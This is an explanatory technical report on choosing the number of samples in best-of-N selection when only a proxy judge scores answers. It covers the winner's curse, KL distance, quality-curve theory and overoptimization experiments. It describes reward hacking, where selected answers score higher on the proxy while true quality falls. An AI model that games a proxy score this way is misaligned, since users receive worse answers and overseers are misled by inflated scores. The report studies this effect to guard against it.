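# Choosing the Number of Samples in Best-of-N Selection When Only a Proxy Judge Is Available

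## Best-of-N selection and why the judge's own score cannot set N

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers a prompt N times, a second program scores the answers, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of the method, also calls it rejection sampling or reranking. For WebGPT, OpenAI's early question-answering model with access to a web browser, picking the best of 64 answers worked better than further training by reinforcement learning.

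Best-of-N selection takes more computation than generating a single answer, so someone has to choose N. The most readily available figure for making that choice is the winning answer's score, which the system computes anyway. However, this score rises with N whether the judge is good, bad or scoring at random.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a user asks why the Berlin Wall fell, and N is 4. The model writes four answers independently of one another. The scoring program, or selection judge, gives each answer a number; the system returns the answer with the highest number and throws the other three away. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write the whole procedure as a five-line algorithm, and it contains nothing beyond these steps. Here are some invented scores, next to the marks that a careful historian might give:

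| Answer | Judge's score | Historian's mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.1 | 6 |
| B | 7.4 | 5 |
| C | 5.0 | 4 |
| D | 7.0 | 8 |

The judge selects B. The judge's number is the proxy score, and the historian's mark stands for the true score, which is the quality one wants, whether or not anyone can measure it (some papers call it the gold reward). On this prompt the judge did worse than a random pick, whose true score would average 5.75. Over many prompts, a decent judge does better than random picking. The quality curve plots the average true score of the selected answer against N, and the best N is where that curve is highest. Overoptimization is the range of N in which the selected answer's proxy score still rises while its true score falls.

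### What does the judging

Many systems use a trained reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and training fits a score r such that the probability of preferring the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well. A winner's score of 3.4 therefore has no meaning by itself.

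Another option is to have a general language model judge the answers, either by grading them one at a time (pointwise) or by comparing two (pairwise). In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but selecting answers by those scores captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would give over random selection. Much of the 0.47 correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the coarse pointwise grades tied in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, pairwise judging raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

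When an answer is either right or wrong, a verifier can accept or reject it, such as by running unit tests on a program or checking a sum for an exact match. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks exist only for some tasks and usually cover a narrow notion of quality. For example, code can pass its tests and still be unreadable.

### Why the winner's score rises with N

If we draw a fifth answer to the Berlin question, it replaces B as the winner only if it scores above 7.4. Otherwise, B remains the winner with the same score. Since an extra answer can't lower the winning score, the winner's average proxy score across prompts never falls as N grows, and it keeps rising as long as higher scores are possible.

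This argument does not depend on the quality of the answers. Suppose a model never answers a prompt correctly, and a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. The chance of getting an accepted answer is 5% with one draw and 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, with 64 draws. The proxy score therefore rises from 5% to about 96% while the true success rate stays at zero.

A flat proxy curve doesn't show where to set N either. With enough draws, a language-model judge that grades from 1 to 10 will give some answer a 10 on most prompts, and the winner's score can't rise any further. The curve then flattens because the scale has a maximum. Quality may still be rising at that point, or it may have started to fall long before.

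Large N also changes which part of the judge matters. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe each answer by its rank u among the answers the model could give to that prompt, with 0 for the lowest-scoring and 1 for the highest-scoring. If Q(u) is the average true score of answers at rank u, the quality curve is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

The weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. At N = 64, close to half of all winners come from the top 1% of the judge's ranking. A judge can be accurate on ordinary pairs of answers but poor in that top 1%, and its average accuracy over ordinary pairs will barely reflect the problem. The formula also uses only ranks, not proxy scores, so stretching or squeezing the judge's scale changes the winner's proxy score at every N but leaves the quality curve unchanged.

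### The winner's curse

The winner's score rises with N, and on average it also overstates the answer's true quality. Suppose two answers each have a true score of 5, and the judge independently scores each one point too high or too low with equal probability. The four equally likely pairs of scores are 6 and 6, 6 and 4, 4 and 6, and 4 and 4. The winner's score is 6 in three of these cases and 4 in one, so it averages 5.5, half a point too high, even though the judge's score for any single answer is right on average. With four such answers, the winner's average score rises to 5.875, but the user still gets an answer with a true score of 5.

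Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that choosing the highest estimate causes it even when the estimates are unbiased. For three equally good options with normally distributed errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. The excess shrinks when the options' true values differ. At a separation of one standard deviation, it is 0.54, corrected from 0.22 in the original article (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

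An inflated score does not by itself mean a wrong pick. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an analysis of randomized experiments, distinguishes overstatement of the chosen option's value from regret, the loss from not choosing the truly best option. It notes that regret depends only on which option wins, not on its estimated value. In the example with two equal answers, the overstatement is half a point and the regret is zero. A large gap between proxy and true score therefore does not prove that N is too high, only that the proxy score is the wrong measure for choosing N.

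How large is the gap? Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out a formula for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring rewrite, and the algebra carries over to answers. Let s be the standard deviation of the true scores among answers to one prompt, e that of the judge's errors, and σ = √(s² + e²) that of the proxy scores. Let κ be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. If quality and errors are normal and independent:

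- the winner's proxy score exceeds the average answer's by σκ;
- its true score exceeds the average by (s²/σ²)·σκ;
- the remainder, (e²/σ²)·σκ, is overstatement.

With σ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Share of the variation in proxy scores that reflects quality | Proxy gain, N = 4 | Proxy gain, N = 16 | True gain, N = 4 | True gain, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.03 | 1.77 | 1.03 | 1.77 |
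| Half | 1.03 | 1.77 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| None | 1.03 | 1.77 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy columns are identical in every row, so someone who sees only the proxy scores cannot distinguish a perfect judge from a random number generator, however many values of N they try. The normal model is also optimistic, because its true score at worst stays flat as N grows. Under some patterns of error, true quality peaks and then falls, even though the proxy columns are the same.

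### How far selection moves the output

Many papers plot quality against a measure of distance instead of N. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers that best-of-N returns and the answers the model gives when it draws only once. For each returned answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, then average over the returned answers. The usual formula, with natural logarithms and the result in units called nats, is

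KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

OpenAI's post offers a helpful way to read the number. Suppose a system keeps drawing until an answer lands in some chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw lands in that set. This converts nats into a degree of pickiness:

| N | KL in nats | As far as accepting only one draw in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 6.3 |
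| 64 | 3.17 | 24 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 377 |

The distance grows slowly with N: going from 64 to 1,024 draws takes sixteen times as much computation and adds less than 3 nats. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true score began to fall, and best-of-N would need around 60,000 draws to reach that distance. This does not show that every N within the computing budget is safe, because the 10-nat figure comes from those reward models and a different method of optimization. OpenAI also warns in the same post that equal distances in nats are not always equivalent.

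The formula is also only an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is close to the true distance when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the N, as with long free text. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, so the distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and grows without limit as N increases. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions are close to this case.

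The KL formula alone can't tell us which N to choose, though, because it depends only on N. A judge that ranked long answers alphabetically would produce the same KL values as an excellent reward model. Plotting quality against KL instead of N only relabels the horizontal axis, so we still have to measure the quality of the selected answers at each N.

### Picking, choosing N and reporting

A best-of-N system uses scores to pick the winner for each prompt, choose N, and report how good the resulting system is. Picking a winner requires only a useful ranking of the answers to one prompt. Choosing N requires comparing the true quality of winners at different N. Reporting requires an estimate of the system's true quality without upward bias.

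When the same judge selects the answers, sets N and provides the reported score, its errors compound. The judge picks answers it overrates, its scores then favor the largest N on offer, and the reported score comes from the N where the overstatement is greatest. In the bottom row of the normal table above, noise alone would make a move from N = 4 to N = 16 look like a gain of 0.74 standard deviations.

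Machine translation researchers call part of this problem metric interference. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary decoding with a relative of best-of-N that draws a pool of candidate translations and uses a metric to choose among them. When the language-model judge Prometheus 2 made the choice, its own average rating of the Chinese-to-English output rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the score from COMET, a metric built for translation, fell from 81.58 to 80.78. A simpler measure of overlap with a reference translation also fell. Neither of these two measures is the true score, but a team that had only Prometheus 2 would have reported a clear success.

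Hu and Tang compared the final scores of their self-improvement loops with accuracy on fresh test items. When the loops reused the same 16 items for every selection decision, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high; with 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points too high. These errors come from small test sets and repeated reuse, so their sizes do not transfer to a reward model, but selecting by a reward model's score also inflates that score.

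The remedy is to grade the winners with a held-out scorer, one that had no part in the selection. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), smaller language models picked the winners and a separate, larger one graded them. By the larger model's grades, the gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 points at N = 40. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) reserves one metric for selection and evaluates the winners with several other metrics and human raters. Held-out scores are much better evidence than the selection judge's own score, although a second model may share some of the first one's errors.

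Choosing N introduces the winner's curse again. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, treat the general case, in which the observed performance of whichever candidate performed best is biased upward. Here, the candidates are values of N. Suppose five values of N all have a true success rate of 70%, and a test measures each with an independent error of 2 points. The highest of the five measurements will average about 72.3%. The bias is smaller if all five are tested on the same prompts, because their errors are then positively correlated. Gui and colleagues address the bias by choosing N on one half of the labeled data and checking the choice on the other half. Fresh items remove the average bias but not the noise. With 64 fresh items, Hu and Tang's estimates of a gain were still off by about 6 points.

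### Three meanings of "which N?"

People who ask for the right N may want to know where quality peaks, where it stops rising noticeably, or where one more sample no longer repays its cost. These can have very different answers on the same curve. Take an invented one:

| N | True score | Gain per extra sample since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | – |
| 4 | 68.0 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 72.0 | 0.33 |
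| 64 | 73.0 | 0.02 |
| 256 | 73.2 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 72.0 | −0.002 |

Among these values, quality peaks at N = 256. If the measurement is accurate only to half a point, the results at 64 and 256 are indistinguishable, and the noticeable rise ends at 64. If each extra sample must add at least a tenth of a point of quality to be worth generating, N should be 16. The peak is the right target only when samples take almost no resources to generate, and some quality curves have no peak. Clear declines in quality were rare on the real candidate pools that Gui and colleagues examined, so in practice the resources needed for each sample will often determine N.

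The theory of when to stop sampling, given the cost of each answer, is well developed. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as a box that costs c to open and holds a reward v. The optimal rule sets a threshold τ so that the expected amount by which one more answer exceeds it, the average of max(0, v − τ), equals c. The system samples until an answer's reward reaches τ, so N varies by prompt. The paper's algorithm, which learns the threshold as it samples, matched the reward of a fixed N with 15–35% fewer answers. *BEACON* (2025) applies a Bayesian rule to the same stopping problem.

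In both methods, however, v is the proxy score. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw carries a penalty of 0.005, the threshold is 0.9 and the system draws ten answers on average. It would draw the same number on average if the scores came from a random number generator with the same distribution.

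## What theory predicts about quality as N grows

If we knew how true quality changes along the judge's ranking, a short calculation would give the curve of quality against N. Theorists have used this calculation to find which shapes the curve can take, and related arguments to study how N should grow as judges improve. They disagree about whether best-of-N is a good method, and one published theorem about the curve's shape needs an extra condition to hold.

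### From the judge's ranking to the quality curve

Gui and colleagues' formula for the quality curve follows from each answer's percentile u, its rank from 0 to 1 among the model's possible answers to the same prompt. A random answer's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so it falls below 0.9 with probability 0.9.

The winner of N draws lands below u only if all N answers do. Since the draws are independent, this has probability u^N. The winner falls below the 90th percentile 66% of the time with four draws and about 0.1% of the time with 64. Differentiating u^N gives the density of the winner's percentile, N·u^(N−1).

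Weighting the average true score at each percentile, now written r(u) instead of Q(u), by this density and adding up gives the quality curve:

f(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Khalaf and colleagues reach the same density by assuming that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is a weak assumption, because converting scores to percentiles spreads them evenly. The formula also holds when answers at the same percentile differ widely in quality, because it uses only their average quality.

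If r(u) = u^k, the integral is N/(N + k), so we can write down the quality curve by hand for any r built from powers of u. With k = 1, the integral is the winner's average percentile, N/(N + 1). For any judge, this rises from 0.5 at N = 1 to 0.8 at N = 4 and 0.985 at N = 64.

### A judge that fails only at the top

Consider an invented judge with

r(u) = u − 0.5u^50.

Over most of the range, u^50 is practically zero, and true quality rises with the judge's ranking. Near the top, the penalty grows fast enough to reverse this rise. Average true quality peaks at 0.918 around the 94th percentile, then falls to 0.69 at the 99th and 0.5 at the 100th, no better than a middling answer. If every answer at percentile u has a true score of exactly r(u), this judge still orders about 98% of random pairs correctly, so it would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test.

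Applying the rule for powers to each part gives

f(N) = N/(N + 1) − 0.5·N/(N + 50).

| N | Winner's average proxy percentile | Winner's average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.763 |
| 11 | 0.917 | 0.827 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.704 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 0.578 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 |

If N is treated as continuous, quality peaks where the benefit from a better-ranked winner and the damage from the faulty top grow at the same rate. The benefit grows at the rate 1/(N + 1)² and the damage at 25/(N + 50)². These are equal when N + 50 = 5(N + 1), which gives N = 11.25. About 20% of winners come from the judge's top 2%, where it performs worst, at N = 11, and about 73% do at N = 64.

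### Four regimes

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways in which true quality can respond to stronger selection. They sort judges into these regimes by the slope of r at the bottom and at the top of the ranking. Here is an invented example of each:

| Regime, with their name for it | Slope of r at u = 0 and u = 1 | Example r(u) | f(1) | f(4) | f(64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain ("monotonic improvement") | +, + | u | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
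| Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | +, − | u − 0.5u^50 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | −, + | 1 − u + 0.8u^5 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Immediate fall ("immediate decline") | −, − | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Quality could plausibly fall and then rise as N grows. A judge might give fairly high scores to fluent, wrong answers and its very highest scores only to fluent, right ones. With small N, best-of-N would then mostly select fluent, wrong answers.

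In this classification, the slope of r at the top is more useful than the slope at the bottom. For large N, f(N) is roughly r(1) − r′(1)/N, where r′ is the slope of r, so the curve eventually rises if r is still rising at the top and eventually falls if r is falling there. The slope at the bottom has little effect at any usable N because winners rarely come from there. For r(u) = 1 + u − 1.5u², the slopes are +1 at the bottom and −2 at the top, which correspond to "rise, then fall" in the table. But the peak is at N = 0.37, below the minimum of one answer, so every increase in N makes this system worse.

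### Can the curve turn more than once?

Khalaf and colleagues also state as a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true score, the quality curve either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. If this were right and measurements were perfect, one could simply raise N until measured quality fell and stop there.

Their proof writes the slope of the quality curve as

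f′(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u)·(1/N + ln u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

The factor 1/N + ln u is negative for low u and positive for high u, and r is never negative, so their product changes sign once as u increases. The proof then applies a theorem of Karlin's on "variation-diminishing" weights. The weights here are N·u^(N−1), which shift steadily towards high u as N grows. If a function of u changes sign once, its average under these weights changes sign at most once as N grows.

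Karlin's theorem does not limit how often f′ changes sign here, because it requires the function to stay the same as N varies. The product changes sign at u = e^(−1/N), which is 0.61 for N = 2 and 0.90 for N = 10, so the function is different for each N.

A gap in a proof doesn't show that the result is false, but a counterexample does. The following one is original to this report, not a published result, so here is the calculation. Take

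r(u) = u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³.

This r is bounded and is never negative between 0 and 1. It rises to 0.175 at the 42nd percentile, dips to 0.134 at the 86th, and recovers to 0.148 at the top. The rule for powers gives

f(N) = N/(N + 1) − 1.776·N/(N + 2) + 0.924·N/(N + 3),

f′(N) = 1/(N + 1)² − 3.552/(N + 2)² + 2.772/(N + 3)².

The slope is +0.0286 at N = 1, −0.0014 at N = 5 and +0.0002 at N = 20. The curve therefore rises, falls and rises again, with a peak near N = 2 and a trough near N = 10:

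| N | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 64 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(N) | 0.1390 | 0.1483 | 0.1423 | 0.1399 | 0.1413 | 0.1451 | 0.1480 |

The theorem allows at most one turning point, but this r produces two, so the theorem is false as stated. The four-regime classification also fails. It would label this r steady gain, despite the two turning points, because the slopes at its two ends are +1 and +0.22.

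The theorem does hold if r itself changes direction at most once. To see why, integrate by parts, which gives

f′(N) = ∫₀¹ r′(u)·(−ln u)·u^N du.

The function multiplying u^N no longer depends on N, and it has the same sign as r′ because −ln u is positive. Suppose r rises up to some percentile c and falls after it. Dividing f′(N) by c^N keeps its sign and turns u^N into (u/c)^N. As N grows, this factor shrinks the positive contributions from u below c and enlarges the negative ones from u above c, so once f′ turns negative it stays negative. The same argument with the signs reversed covers an r that falls and then rises. More generally, the quality curve has no more turning points than r.

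The condition holds for the invented judge whose top scores are faulty, and may well hold for many real judges. But it is an assumption about how the judge errs, and it does not follow from the true score being bounded.

In the counterexample, quality never quite returns to its first peak, so someone who stopped at the first drop would have lost nothing. With slightly different coefficients, r(u) = u − 1.9u² + 1.05u³, quality falls from 0.137 at N = 2 to 0.132 at N = 6, then passes its earlier peak at N = 17 and reaches 0.145 at N = 64. A search that stopped at the first drop would have chosen N = 2. Methods that look for a zero slope can also fail, because the slope is zero at the bottom of a trough too. It is safer to measure quality over the whole feasible range of N before choosing.

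### Averaging over prompts

The analysis so far covers one prompt, but choosing a single N for a whole system requires the average quality across prompts. The same formula applies if we rank each answer only against other answers to the same prompt and let r(u) be the average true score at percentile u across prompts. But the averaged r can have a more complicated shape than the r for any single prompt.

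A mix of two kinds of prompts can have a quality curve with two turning points even when neither kind's curve has more than one. Suppose half of a system's prompts are easy questions on which the answers the judge ranks highest are bad, with r(u) = u − 0.9u³. For these prompts, quality peaks at N = 2 and then falls. The other half are hard questions on which good answers are very rare but the judge ranks them highest, with r(u) = u^500. For these, quality rises with every extra draw. The combined curve starts at 0.138, peaks at 0.155 at N = 2, falls to 0.103 at N = 26, and rises to 0.223 at N = 256.

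Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. If quality peaks at N = 4 for some prompts, N = 20 for others and N = 100 for others, the average curve may be nearly flat from 4 to 100, even though any single N in that range can lose a lot of quality on particular prompts. A system that could distinguish these kinds of prompt would do better with a different N for each.

### Is best-of-N statistically suboptimal?

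The percentile formula describes a known judge. Another line of theory assumes only that the judge's average error is small and derives worst-case guarantees for best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N can fall well short of the best possible guarantee. Sriraman and Block (2026) concluded in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that well-tuned best-of-N is essentially optimal. These results don't formally contradict each other, because the two papers use different measures of the judge's error and of success.

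Huang and colleagues define the judge's error ε as the root-mean-square gap between proxy and true score over the model's ordinary answers. They compare best-of-N with some better way of answering, the comparator, and ask how far best-of-N's average true score falls short of it. The shortfall depends on coverage, C, which measures how rare the comparator's answers are among the model's own. If the comparator always answers from the best 1% of the model's output, C is 100. For scores between 0 and 1, and once N is large enough relative to C, the shortfall is at most a constant times

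C·log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The part that shrinks with N reflects the chance that none of the N draws was good enough. The part that grows, ε√N, comes from the judge's errors. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the mean squared error among winners is at most Nε², and its square root is at most ε√N.

Overstatement can come close to this limit if the judge's errors are concentrated among its highest scores. Suppose the judge is perfect except in the top 1/N of its scores, where it is off by ε√N. Its root-mean-square error is then exactly ε, but about 63% of winners come from that top 1/N. The invented judge with the faulty top has an ε of 0.05 when its score is taken as the percentile. The limit on its overstatement is therefore 0.17 at N = 11 and 0.40 at N = 64, while the actual overstatement is 0.09 and 0.28.

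Balancing the two parts makes N proportional to (C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the remaining shortfall then shrinks roughly like ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than ε, and a more elaborate method by the same researchers reaches that rate. Best-of-N is "suboptimal" in the sense that it can't reach that rate in general. The researchers prove this by constructing cases in which its shortfall is about ε^(2/3) whatever N is. With ε = 0.001 and constants ignored, the shortfall is 0.01 for best-of-N in those cases and 0.001 for the more elaborate method.

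Whether best-of-N reaches the optimal rate in ε also depends on the comparator. If the comparator makes no answer more than C∞ times as likely as the model does, the chance of missing good answers falls exponentially with N. N then only needs to grow like C∞·log(1/ε), and best-of-N reaches the optimal rate up to a logarithmic factor. The comparator that answers from the best 1% has C∞ = 100. Huang and colleagues expect C∞ to be far larger than C in general, because a good comparator may make a few rare answers vastly more likely than the model does.

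Sriraman and Block object to measuring a judge's error by mean squared error, because multiplying all the judge's scores by ten changes the error without changing which answers best-of-N picks. They also doubt that a numerical true score means much when people only say which of two answers they prefer. So they measure the judge's error as the rate δ at which it disagrees with the true ranking on random pairs of answers, counting each tie as half a disagreement. They measure success by the win rate, the probability that the selected answer beats a random answer from the model.

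Under these definitions, the loss from the judge's errors is at most about N·δ, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound adds a second term for the part of the comparator that about N draws are too few to imitate. There is also a proof that no method limited to drawing answers and scoring them can guarantee a bound better than this by more than a logarithmic factor. If the comparator's chi-squared distance from the model is D, the two terms balance when N is near √(D/δ).

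The suboptimality vanishes because, as Sriraman and Block explain, the hard cases in the earlier paper barely affect a win rate. Those cases involve rare answers with large differences in true score, and a win rate counts every loss the same, however much worse the answer was. A win rate is reasonable for a writing assistant that users compare with a rival, but it seems a poor measure for medical advice, where a rare dangerous answer matters far more than many small improvements in wording. Sriraman and Block also show that a small δ does not guarantee a small shortfall in average true score.

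Experiments have not settled the matter either. Huang and colleagues report several cases in which their more elaborate method reached a higher true score than best-of-N. Sriraman and Block note that, in the same experiments, best-of-N mostly did better when its N was well tuned. However, that comparison assumes the right N is known, and in practice the user doesn't know it.

### Softer selection

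Both papers accept that best-of-N can get worse when N is too large, and both propose selection rules that avoid this. Sriraman and Block's rule draws N answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M of the judge's ranking. Extra draws then don't push the choice closer to the very top of the ranking, and the rule's guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

This method works well on the invented judge with the faulty top. With many draws and M = 7, the average true score is 0.860, compared with 0.827 for best-of-N at its peak. With M = 64, it is 0.646, which is worse than ordinary best-of-64. The method protects against a large N, but someone still has to choose M, and that choice depends on r just as the choice of N did. Inference-time pessimism, a method from Huang and colleagues, gives answers with higher scores a greater chance of selection, up to a limit, and also has a setting to tune.

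*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a third variant, soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to e^(β × proxy score). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. When the scores are percentiles and N is very large, β = 12 makes the top-ranked answers about 12 times as likely as in a single draw, and drawing more answers does not raise that figure.

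Their limit on the shortfall of ordinary best-of-N, with scores between 0 and 1, is

e_max·(√A + √B) + √(2·log(1 + (A − 1)/N)).

Here e_max is the judge's largest error on any answer the model might give. A is one divided by the probability that the model writes one of the judge's top-scoring answers, and B is the same for the truly best answers. This expression falls steadily towards a floor as N grows. That is consistent with the other results, because the expression is only an upper limit on the shortfall, and the shortfall itself need not fall. The floor can also be too high to be informative. For the invented judge, e_max is 0.5, so if A and B are both 100, the floor is 10, although the shortfall can't exceed 1.

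The guarantee for soft best-of-N replaces e_max² with a gentler average of the squared errors but adds a term, log(B)/β. Softening therefore gives the better guarantee when the judge's worst errors are much larger than its typical ones. The researchers tested this with Olmo-2 1B, a small language model, on prompts meant to expose unsafe behavior, and used a separate language model's grades as the true score. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, and soft selection made the drop smaller.

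The later conference version, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), converts both proxy and true scores to percentiles before measuring error. A judge that only stretches the true scale then has no error, so multiplying scores by ten no longer counts against it. Aminian and colleagues also note that a faulty judge is necessary for overoptimization but not sufficient, because quality falls only once selection is strong enough for the damage from the errors to outweigh the gain.

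### Why the theorems don't give a number

Here is how each result would have N change if the judge's error fell to a tenth of its size, with everything else fixed and logarithmic factors ignored except where the rule itself is a logarithm:

| Result | Measure of judge error | Measure of success | Change in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, general comparator | Root-mean-square error ε | Average true score | 4.6 times as large |
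| Huang and colleagues, comparator with limited boost | Root-mean-square error ε | Average true score | Larger by about 2.3·C∞ |
| Sriraman and Block | Disagreement on pairs δ | Win rate | 3.2 times as large |
| Aminian and colleagues, ordinary best-of-N | Largest error on any answer | Average true score | No finite N minimizes the limit |

These results give rates of change, which can't determine the best N without a starting point. The constants in the first three results are unspecified, so the same theorem can be consistent with a recommended N of 20 or 200. Coverage is also unknown in practice, because it depends on how often the model produces answers of a certain quality, which nobody has yet measured. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it "may be impossible to know" where overoptimization begins, especially for individual prompts.

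Even exact constants and an exact ε wouldn't show whether quality falls at large N, because ε reduces the judge's errors to a single number. The invented judge, r(u) = u − 0.5u^50, and a second judge, r(u) = u − 0.165u^5, both have a root-mean-square error of 0.05 if we take percentiles as the scores, so the theory gives the same result for both when the comparator is the same. The first judge's quality curve peaks at N = 11 and then falls. The second judge's errors are spread more widely and are never large enough to reverse the ranking, so its curve keeps rising, from 0.803 at N = 11 to 0.832 at N = 64 and towards a limit of 0.835.

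Estimating ε or δ would require true scores for a sample of answers. Anyone who has those scores can use them to estimate r(u) and put it into the percentile formula, without needing a worst-case theorem. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for setting N, takes such paired proxy and true scores as its input. The sample also has to include answers from the top of the judge's ranking, where many winners come from when N is large. Of 100 answers drawn at random, on average only one is in the judge's top 1%.

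## Experiments in which the true score was known

Some researchers get enough true scores for the answers the judge rates highest by choosing tasks where true scores are very easy to obtain. They can then use a weaker judge to select from thousands of answers per prompt, look up the true score of each selected answer, and plot the judge's score and the true score against N.

### Two sources of cheap true scores

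One source of true scores is an answer key. A model writes several solutions to each math problem, a judge that can't see the key picks one, and the researchers compare that solution's final answer with the key.

Open-ended requests have no key, so researchers use a large reward model in place of the people whose preferences matter. They call it the gold model and treat its score as the true score. The experiment then has four steps:

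1. A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and the gold model marks the one it scores higher.
2. The researchers train a smaller reward model on these pairs. This is the selection judge.
3. The language model writes many new answers per prompt, and both reward models score them.
4. For each N, the selection judge picks the winners, and the researchers average the winners' proxy and gold scores.

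The same experiment would be very expensive with human labels, because the quality differences between neighboring values of N are small and take many labels to detect.

### A math judge that peaked at about 400

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early result in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model of the same size to predict the mark. They called this judge a verifier, although it gives a probability instead of accepting or rejecting.

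On test problems, accuracy rose with N up to about 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that get high scores from the judge, which a large enough search eventually finds. For most of their tests they set N to 100, which gave most of the benefit with a quarter as many samples.

The true score here measures only whether the final answer is correct. Some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and both the training labels and the test count them as correct.

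### A formula for the quality curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the gold-model design. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their judges had between 3 million and 3 billion. They found that the gold score of the winner, measured from its level at N = 1, follows

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

KL is the distance given in the first section, log N − (N − 1)/N. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β controls how fast the damage from the judge's errors builds up. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β.

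Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, and the formula still fitted, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

Suppose a judge's peak is at N = 64. The formula then gives these values, whatever the height of the peak:

| N | Share of the peak gain |
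|---|---|
| 4 | 70% |
| 16 | 94% |
| 64 | 100% |
| 256 | 96% |
| 1,024 | 87% |
| 60,000 | 40% |

Choosing an N four times too large or too small reduces the gain by only about 5%. But the best N is very sensitive to the judge, because N grows roughly exponentially with d². If α/β is a quarter larger, the best N rises from 64 to about 390.

Both constants changed smoothly with the judge's size, and selecting with larger judges gave higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised true scores and reduced overoptimization.

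The size of the model generating the answers mattered less for the choice of N. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and therefore at almost the same N. They tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence that an N tuned for one model will suit the model that replaces it.

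The normal model of the winner's curse rules out this fall in true quality, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, their judges' errors must be of some other kind.

### Noisy labels

The gold model in that experiment labeled every pair consistently, unlike human annotators. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simulator of human feedback that includes this inconsistency. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt matched those of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. However, the GPT-4 labels varied too little, and experiments with them gave misleading results on overoptimization. The final simulator therefore used 13 different artificial annotators and flipped 25% of the preferences at random.

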